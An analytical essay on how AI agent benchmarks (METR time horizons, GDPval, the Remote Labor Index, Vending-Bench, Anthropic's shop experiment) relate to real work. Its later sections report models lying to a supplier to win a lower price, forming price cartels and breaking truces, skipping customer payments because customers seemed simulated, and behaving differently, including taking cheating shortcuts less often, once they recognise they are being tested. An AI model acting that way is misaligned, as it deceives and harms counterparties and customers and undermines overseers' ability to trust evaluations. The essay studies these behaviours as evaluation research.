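METR's 2025 comparison covered nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On tests that required operating a computer's screen or browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming task might therefore manage only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through menus. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one cause. The paper that introduced OSWorld, one of these tests, attributed 75% of failures to them.

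The size of this gap is uncertain. METR lacked task-by-task results for the computer tests, so it assumed that the success rate fell with task length as steeply as on its software tasks. If it actually falls much more gradually, these horizons could be very inaccurate.

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" when it is uneven compared with a person's. The Center for AI Safety gives examples from freelance work. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but current models still can't do it, nor can they test a real-time game by playing it. Yet models can finish some digital art in minutes when it might take a person hours. Much of an illustrator's time goes into drawing each part by hand, which an image generator doesn't have to do.

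Length should predict failure best when the extra time goes into more steps that must all succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes a test, MATH², whose problems combine several mathematical skills. Models' success rates on these problems are roughly the product of their success rates on each skill. A model that gets each of two skills right 80% of the time would solve about 64% of problems that need both.

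Some tasks take longer without being harder. A longer video takes more time to watch, but a question about it may be no harder to answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR did not consider meaningful. Similarly, a freelance client who orders six furniture layouts instead of one pays for more hours, but a model that can draw one layout well can probably draw six.

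The study by Mertens and colleagues may have the same problem as the video tests. Models had to keep every answer under 700 words, whether the task would take a person an hour or a week. The researchers argue that this limit would hurt performance most on long tasks and so make the curve steeper. But 700 words probably cover only part of a week's work, and the workers could rate only what the model wrote.

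### Could the mix of work hide a decline?

The Center's examples compare different kinds of work, so they don't show whether a long illustration job is harder for a model than a short one. Within every trade, success rates could fall as jobs get longer, yet still look flat overall if the trades that suit models tend to have longer jobs. Here is an invented example with two trades.

| | Short jobs | Long jobs |
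|---|---|---|
| Success in trade A | 30% | 20% |
| Success in trade B | 5% | 0% |
| Share of jobs from trade A | 20% | 50% |
| Success overall | 10% | 10% |

The model's overall success rate is 10% on both short jobs (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%) and long jobs (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0%). It does worse on long jobs in both trades, but the long-job average is raised by trade A, where the model succeeds more often and which makes up half of the long jobs but only a fifth of the short ones.

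Mertens and colleagues' data allow a test of this explanation for text tasks. They fitted a separate curve to each of 22 groups of occupations. If the mix were hiding a steep decline, the curves for these groups should be steeper than the curve for the data as a whole, but only four were. The steepest was for personal care and service, where a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by 9.7 percentage points from a 60% baseline. Eleven groups showed no statistically significant decline.

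The mix of tasks in this study makes the decline look slightly steeper than it is. Engineering and computing tasks averaged more than 20 hours and had success rates of about 55%, while healthcare support tasks averaged 1.3 hours and had a success rate of 68%. The curve became somewhat flatter when the researchers adjusted for occupation and other differences.

GDPval's decline could have a similar cause. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. If the tasks in those sectors are shorter than average, models would do better on short tasks overall even if length made no difference within an occupation. The paper gives results by occupation and by length, but not by both together. The five public tasks per occupation are too few for that breakdown, though the full set of 30 might be enough.

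The explanation for the RLI is still unsettled. Its projects require finished files, so the result for text answers may not apply to them. Its categories are also broad, so short and long projects in the same category may need different skills.

### Low scores and rough estimates of hours

When a model fails almost every task, its results are little help in judging whether longer tasks are harder for it. Manus, the best system in the RLI's 2025 tests, passed six projects, so few that chance could easily explain how they were spread across short and long jobs. High scores can cause the same problem. METR found that the time humans took on a set of hard science questions predicted GPT-4 Turbo's failures but only weakly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly.

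By July 2026, low scores no longer explained the flat curve. Claude Fable 5 had an average pass rate of 15.8% on the RLI. If its success fell with length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, then given the published spread of project lengths, it would pass about 25% of the shorter half of the projects and 6% of the longer half. Among the roughly 200 projects with recorded hours, that would be about 26 passes against 6, and chance would almost never produce an even split instead. But a decline as slight as the one Mertens and colleagues found would not be detectable in so few passes.

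Errors in the recorded hours could also flatten the curve. If freelancers misremember their hours, some short projects get counted as long ones, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. But if these errors are random and unrelated to price, the 0.785 correlation between hours and price means that at least 62% of the variation in log hours reflects real differences in hours worked. Even the largest errors consistent with this would make a β of 0.8 look like roughly 0.5, which is still steep enough to notice.

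The errors might be larger if some freelancers calculated their hours from the price, because both figures could then be wrong together. Random errors alone still wouldn't turn a decline into a rise. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical time estimate in their own study would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference between their slope and METR's. They consider errors that large implausible.

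The choice of projects may also have weakened the relationship between project length and failure in the RLI. If the writing jobs that Mazeika and colleagues left out were shorter than average, excluding them removed successes mainly among the short projects.

The index's developers could settle much of this without revealing the private projects by publishing each project's category, its hours and whether each model passed. Anyone could then check whether models succeed less often on longer projects within the same category. Claude Fable 5.2's roughly 99 passes would make this a much stronger test than Fable 5's 38. If a decline was hard to detect because scores were low, it should also begin to show in the newer model's results.

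Timing new freelancers on a sample of the projects would show how much the reported hours matter. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) already does something similar for office work. It records how long at least two people take to complete each task, and adds a third if their times differ widely. The benchmark also includes an estimated market price for each task, so researchers could compare how well time and price predict a model's failures.

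### METR's defence of the trend

METR doesn't claim that one time horizon applies to all work. The original paper's author argues in the January 2026 note that the important result was "the slope of the long-run trend" in software and research tasks, not any single model's time horizon.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through that year. A developer could have raised its model's horizon a lot by improving the model on a few of those tasks, which is one good reason not to rely on a single figure.

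How people use a model can also change the result. Anthropic (2026) estimated success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about two million records of actual use. The estimated success rate fell to 50% at a task length of about 3.5 hours for requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface and about 19 hours in its chat app, compared with about 2 hours on METR's tasks.

People using the chat app can break a job into parts and correct mistakes as they go. They also tend to bring work they expect Claude to manage. According to Anthropic's full report, Claude estimated both how long each task would take a person and whether each attempt had succeeded, so the 19-hour figure is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

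The growth trend is more reliable than the individual horizon figures. METR found that the slope of success against task length was similar for weaker and stronger models on its software tasks, so each doubling of the horizon reflects about the same improvement in the odds of success. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't have to be converted into human hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The rapid growth on METR's chart therefore doesn't depend on hours being the right unit, even if a particular horizon does.

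The defence is weaker when people compare trends between fields, because doubling times depend on the slope as well as on how fast models improve. The slope can also be shallow within a single field. SWE-Lancer's jobs are software work, but price didn't predict success on them. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the curve for computing and mathematical occupations is nearly as flat as the one for all occupations together.

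When longer tasks aren't harder, METR recommends reporting a plain percentage score, as the Center for AI Safety does for the RLI. The percentage shows how often a model succeeds on those tasks, but it can't be converted into the length of project the model could handle.

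## What the tests remove from ordinary work

To grade a task fairly, someone has to decide beforehand what the worker will know and what counts as finished. In ordinary work, both are often left open. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and METR's task suite therefore simplify or omit a great deal of that work, including much of what requires open-world competence.

### Work that never entered the paid-work tests

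GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but have never written down. It also excludes manual work and tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The model gets all the context in one request and submits its files without receiving a reply. About a third of the tasks come with no reference files, and the median task has one.

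A financial manager who has to report on why a department overspent might look up invoices in the company's accounting system and ask the department head about one of them. GDPval can include this report only if someone has already exported the invoices and written down the department head's answer. Professionals who reviewed the public tasks gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation, but a task can ask for a typical report and still supply facts that the worker would normally have to gather.

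Mazeika and colleagues applied similar filters to freelance work. They recruited only from Upwork categories where one freelancer can finish a job remotely without talking to the client, which excluded project management and coaching. They also left out open-ended contracts and jobs that involve a client's live services, such as testing a website that is already running. Evaluators had to be able to judge the result immediately. This ruled out search engine optimisation, because the client has to wait to see whether the website rises in the search rankings.

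The paper names 18 excluded categories, including recruiting, customer service and public relations. About 45 categories remained eligible, but only 23 have projects in the final index. Bookkeeping and information security are not among the 18, but neither appears in the paper's list of included categories.

Leaving out writing that AI could already do lowers the automation rate, while leaving out jobs that need a conversation with the client probably raises it. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of freelance work that AI could do. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out.

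The index also contains only jobs that ended well. Each project needed a human deliverable that a reasonable client would accept, so a job that failed because the client kept changing the request or stopped answering could not qualify. Those jobs would probably have been the best tests of whether an agent can cope without a prepared setting.

### What happens when the instructions are shorter

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GDPval's thorough instructions help. The original requests often specify where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The researchers removed much of this guidance, cutting the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. Experts then graded GPT-5's work as before.

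GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates cannot be compared with GPT-5's 39% in the main results.

Part of the drop may come from the comparison itself. The professional who made the human version had also written the full request. If GPT-5's work from the short requests was compared with those same human versions, the model had less information than the professionals did. Giving the short requests to other professionals would show how much of the drop is specific to the model.

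In another way, the experiment was easy, because the data were still in the folder and a professional could often infer the right format from common practice. A harder version of the overspending department example would leave out the explanation for one invoice and let the model ask for it, perhaps from someone who takes a day to answer. Neither the short requests nor the RLI, which forbids questions, tests whether a model notices that it needs to ask.

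### METR's messiness scores

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR explains that such tasks can overstate real-world ability even when the scoring is accurate, because any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for themselves, which is hard.

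For the original 2025 study, METR's researchers tried to measure how much this tidiness matters. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, which are common properties of real work that they expected to make a task harder for AI. A task gets one point for each factor it has.

| Part of the task | Factors that add a point |
|---|---|
| Origin and goal | It represents real work that nobody has simplified; some scoring criteria are unstated; the result must be useful as well as meet the letter of the instructions; a program can't do all the scoring |
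| Setting | It changes even if the agent does nothing; the agent can't easily tell which effects it caused; the situation is unusual enough to make a routine job hard |
| Room for error | A limited resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting point; an early mistake can permanently lower the score; the task provides no way to check the answer |
| What the agent must do | Find out things it couldn't have known; coordinate with others or run several processes in real time; modify itself or build itself a new tool; make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
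| Opposition | Another agent or program exploits its weak moves |

The definitions are specific. For example, a task gets the point for irreversible mistakes if a professional at the 20th percentile of ability would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the job.

Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, except those that take a person less than a minute. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

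The researchers then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

The researchers chose messiness factors they thought would trouble the models of the time, so their list is likely to miss kinds of mess that models handle well and may exaggerate the effect of messiness in general. In one experiment, they took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped naming the relevant document in the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

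The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", while the document called itself the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't give the name, it searched more broadly. The researchers made only about a hundred runs, so the improvement could be chance. But the change that doubled the time humans took clearly didn't hurt o1 in the same way.

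Models improved as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. That is about 1.4 points a month, so a penalty of 8 points equals roughly six months of progress. The conversion is crude because the 8-point figure comes from tasks of all lengths, and models have improved faster since May 2025.

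Extending the same line to much messier work would be a mistake. No task scored above 8 points, so the researchers could not check whether the penalty keeps growing at that rate or whether progress stays equally fast on messier tasks. Producing a research paper, for example, would involve 6 to 12 more of these factors than the average METR task, and extending the line would imply a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower.

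### The three measures compared

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of work | 44 occupations, mostly documents | 23 freelance categories, mostly multimedia | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Real origin | Past work, or tasks modelled on it | Mostly completed freelance jobs | Mostly built for testing |
| Missing context | Very little, except in the separate experiment | Very little | Little, though some tasks require a search |
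| Changing conditions | None | None | Few tasks |
| Feedback over time | None | None | Immediate results from running code |
| Other people | None | None | None |
| Irreversible errors | None during the work | None during the work | Few tasks |

The two paid-work tests improve on METR's by using more varied tasks drawn from paid work. They also judge results by a professional standard, which matters because an automated check can pass code that a maintainer would reject. For a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can produce a usable care plan or animation, these tests are a better guide than a time horizon.

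The tests are also poor at measuring how an agent copes with the unexpected, though METR's tasks are slightly better at it. In those tasks, an agent that runs a faulty command gets an error message and has to try something else. METR's researchers examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that over a third failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. For o1, only 2 of 32 failures had that cause. GDPval's graders see only the finished files, so they couldn't have told whether a model had stopped repeating failed actions.

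The same researchers found that agents often acted before looking for information. In one task, agents were told that a file in their folder explained how to use a programming interface. Even agents that eventually succeeded typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. That was in early 2025, and newer models may be more careful. In most METR tasks, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, so agents have little reason to look first, whereas guessing commands in a bank's payment system could lock the account.

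When mistakes have serious consequences, a 50% or even 80% success rate isn't enough. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

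The tests involve no other people, which makes very long horizons hard to interpret because most projects that take months involve collaboration. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or entirely alone. Its data can't show which.

Some newer tests restore parts of ordinary work. DeliverBench, for example, adds client comments during a project, and JobBench requires the AI to choose between conflicting sources. These tests show that designers can test how AI handles missing context and changing conditions and still grade the work, although scripted comments are simpler than those from a real client.

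### How much of the labour market benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The researchers sampled 10,288 tasks and used GPT-5 to match each one to job families and work activities in the O*NET database. People who checked 90 of the tasks agreed with the matches about 90% of the time.

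No benchmark covered more than GDPval. Based on the percentages in the paper, it covered 11 of 23 job families and 24 of 41 work activities, close to the 26 activities that Patwardhan and colleagues counted themselves. All 43 benchmarks together covered only 13 job families and 35 activities. The RLI covered 5 families and 7 activities, but Wang and colleagues had only nine of its 240 projects, so these counts are weak evidence of what the full index covers. Wang and colleagues didn't include METR's suite.

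Even these figures overstate coverage, because a whole job family counts as covered if it has one matching task. Most of the tasks are in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%.

Benchmarks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they test. Their tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, and very few involve interacting with others, although most jobs do. Wang and colleagues analysed records of agents at work and found that the agents did best at self-contained thinking and production and struggled more with finding information and coordinating with people. If that is still true, a benchmark of mostly self-contained tasks will overstate how well agents do at work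 in general.

### Evidence from outside the tests

If the parts of a job that benchmarks omit matter, AI should increase finished output less than it increases output at the stages benchmarks test. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. To check whether developers adopted tools when they were about to get busier anyway, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

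Developers who used autocomplete and both main kinds of coding agent wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The supply of new apps in app stores generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied.

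Demirer and colleagues think the remaining human stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, hold output back. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-produced work and human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows the effect:

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

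Here x is the amount of code and h is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1 and x rises to 2.8 while h stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

This supports the view that a high score for writing code is weak evidence that AI can do the whole job. It doesn't show that AI would fail at the later stages. People may have kept those stages because AI was worse at them, or because they wanted to stay responsible for what they published, and we can't tell which from GitHub's records. An agent working without supervision wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to what it could do alone. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

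Freelance markets are even harder to compare with test scores. OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. The RLI's projects are fixed, and most of those with a known date are from the five years before the index came out. An AI system could therefore complete a growing share of the RLI's projects while clients move on to jobs the index doesn't include.

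The UCLA study that SmarterArticles describes found that demand fell for the freelance work most exposed to language models, but this doesn't show that AI meets a professional standard. Some clients may have settled for a worse logo or article because it cost them almost nothing, and an RLI evaluator would have failed that work. The study and the RLI also cover different jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, which is probably among the most exposed types of freelance work.

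Steady employment is equally weak evidence that a benchmark score is too high. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that an occupation may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs someone to be accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand enough to create jobs.

Companies that give jobs to AI agents could provide a more direct check on the benchmarks by recording which stages the agents finished, when they asked for information and where a person had to take over. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' coding agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, are a start, but OpenAI's staff know the agents unusually well.

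## Tests in which other agents bargain, compete or deceive

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the only other party is a client who never replies, and nobody wants the AI to do badly. Most work involves people with their own interests, who can obstruct an agent to different degrees.

| Other party | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive client | Supplies a request and judges the result | A homeowner orders six furniture layouts |
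| Bargaining partner | Wants a deal, but on better terms for itself | A wholesaler asks too much for cola |
| Competitor | Wants the same customers or resources | A second vending machine opens next door and undercuts the first |
| Deceiver | Gives false information to gain at the agent's expense | A supplier takes payment for goods that never arrive |
| Adaptive defender | Watches the agent and changes its methods to stop it | A bank investigator finds one false invoice and checks the rest |

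The steps of this scale are uneven, and a clumsy fraud can be easier to handle than a skilled negotiator. The last step also differs in kind, because a defender wants the agent to fail and so has a reason to keep going. Competitors and deceivers want something for themselves and usually lose interest once there is nothing to gain.

GDPval and the RLI are at the first step of the scale. Several other tests reach the middle, often with AI models playing the other parties.

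### Agents that haggle for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell and what prices they would accept. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals with no human help. In the run that employees honored by exchanging the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

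Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus got better deals. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying.

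A seller who faces an Opus buyer instead of a Haiku buyer loses an estimated $2.45, about 12% of the average price of $20. The raw averages suggest a larger loss, since Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those deals involved different items. The $2.45 doesn't isolate the opponent's effect either, because it covers only deals that closed, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

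People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Asking the client is therefore a poor way to judge bargaining, because a client who sees only the final price can't tell what a tougher negotiator would have got. A GDPval grader would have the same trouble judging whether a well-written contract gave away too much.

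Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. But the traders were colleagues exchanging ping-pong balls and paintings, and Anthropic had not designed the market to be adversarial.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had AI models run a simulated vending machine. Each decision was simple, but a run lasted for millions of words. Every model had some runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up. Petersson also noted that many scenarios for dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital, an ability this test measures on a tiny scale.

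The current version is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders from them by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses that payment for more than ten days in a row.

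This version is on the second and fourth steps of the scale because of its suppliers. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can from the agent, and dishonest ones quote absurd prices or use bait-and-switch tactics. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand a refund.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance in the autumn table, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The record has risen by about $822 a month.

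Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. On GDPval, by contrast, the best models match or beat professionals in most comparisons.

Profit depends partly on luck. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, so the $245 difference is too small to show which model is better. Profit also reflects several skills. According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and find good prices, either by negotiating hard or by finding better suppliers. A model could therefore raise its score by staying organised, without getting better at dealing with people who want its money.

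### The same models with and without rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade, email each other and agree on prices, but each is scored on its own balance. Rivals respond to an agent's actions, most obviously by undercutting its prices.

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models alone and then against one another. This comes close to measuring what opposition costs.

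| Model | Alone, average of six runs | With two rivals, average of four games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The last column combines the effect of opposition with the effect of sharing the location's customers. A machine would probably earn less beside two others even if their owners never reacted. Rivals can also help the agent by selling it stock or agreeing to keep prices high. To separate these effects, Andon Labs could place the agent beside two machines with fixed prices, then replace them with live rivals. The further change in profit would show the effect of opponents who respond. Similarly, running the solo test with only honest suppliers would show how deception affects profit.

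GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but if all three players were equally good, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's lead of more than $2,400 in average balance is stronger evidence that it played better.

Rivals can also change which model comes out ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 made 45% more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone, but GPT-5.5 won when they met in the Arena in April. The Arena result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman. An agent can lose to competitors by charging too much. Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, but Claude Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its rivals' and refused to lower the price after sales stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning".

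Some models tried to escape the price war by fixing prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 truces that Opus 5 broke with its partners, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54 in refunds over those six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

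Agents also deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. This shows that the model will lie for an advantage and can choose a useful lie, but it is weak evidence that the lie would work on a person, since a real wholesaler who doubted the figure could ask to see an invoice. Lying wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra got one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

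### Do the best paid workers run the best business?

In May, Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished behind both, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The RLI ranked the three models in the opposite order, with Fable 5 first and GPT-5.5 last.

The autumn's models show a similar mismatch, even without rivals.

| Model | RLI automation rate | Vending-Bench 2, alone |
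|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 12th place |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $15,515 |

GDPval doesn't reliably predict the business results either. OpenAI's models took the top two places on Vending-Bench 2 in September, but none of them was among the top 15 entries on GDPval-AA in late November. In April, human graders had put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on GDPval. GPT-5.5 also did better in the Arena, but Opus 4.7 had the higher balance when each model ran alone.

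Some rankings do agree. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, an index of tests in fields such as finance and software, gave GPT-6 Astra 63.1% and Grok 4.7 55.0% in October, the same order as on Vending-Bench 2. There are too few models and games here to conclude that skill at paid work makes an agent worse at business. But a company that used the RLI to choose an agent to buy its supplies would have chosen badly.

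The rankings may also differ because the tests involve different work. Running a vending machine requires months of consistent record-keeping and none of the RLI's animation or 3D modelling. Comparing the rankings therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the other agents.

### A real shop with mischievous customers

Human opponents are more inventive than simulated suppliers. Anthropic discovered this when it put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office to see how Vending-Bench results would carry over to the physical world. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

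Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, take payment before placing an order and browse the web to compare suppliers. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

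Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it provided little independent check on Claudius's decisions.

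The shop was still easy to manipulate. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Someone else on the staff claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it, got confused about what the vote was for and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash.

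The fall in discounts is hard to interpret because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and so did the customers' behavior. They got tired of asking for discounts and, as Anthropic says, "moved on to other tricks". If people stop asking for discounts, an agent can give fewer of them without having become more resistant. Anthropic later gave Wall Street Journal reporters access to the shop, and they found new ways to get things for free.

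Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful, which made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, more knowledge of accounting or law wouldn't be enough to fix them. The same eagerness probably raises scores on GDPval, where doing what the request asks is nearly always right.

### Trusting too much and too little

Newer models are not always harder to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It was also worse at haggling and accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 got.

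Memory loss may have been part of the cause. The model did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. At the maximum, it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to condense its memory more than twice as often to make room. Andon Labs suspects that useful information was lost when the memory was condensed. An agent that loses its record of which supplier cheated it can fall for the same fraud again, so resistance to manipulation may depend on the scaffold and settings as well as on the model.

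Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. It recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it questioned whether its trading partners were real. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

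Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, because some suppliers in the test do cheat. But an agent that distrusts every supplier also loses good deals. The final balance doesn't separate money lost to fraud from money lost by turning away honest wholesalers. Reporting the two losses separately would show whether newer models are better at telling honest suppliers from dishonest ones. The rising record on Vending-Bench 2 doesn't show this, because profits can grow faster than losses from fraud.

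### When the agent thinks nothing is real

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that believes it is handling someone's money. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only "part of the simulation". Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

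Models' awareness of being tested seems to be becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that this awareness had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. It is unclear whether such awareness raises or lowers scores in a business simulation. Fable 5.2 may have lost profits through needless suspicion, but knowing how the test sets its prices could have helped it.

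Tests with real businesses remove some of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, models thought up businesses and ran them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting. They could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver every order within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

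| Model | Sales, five businesses together | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
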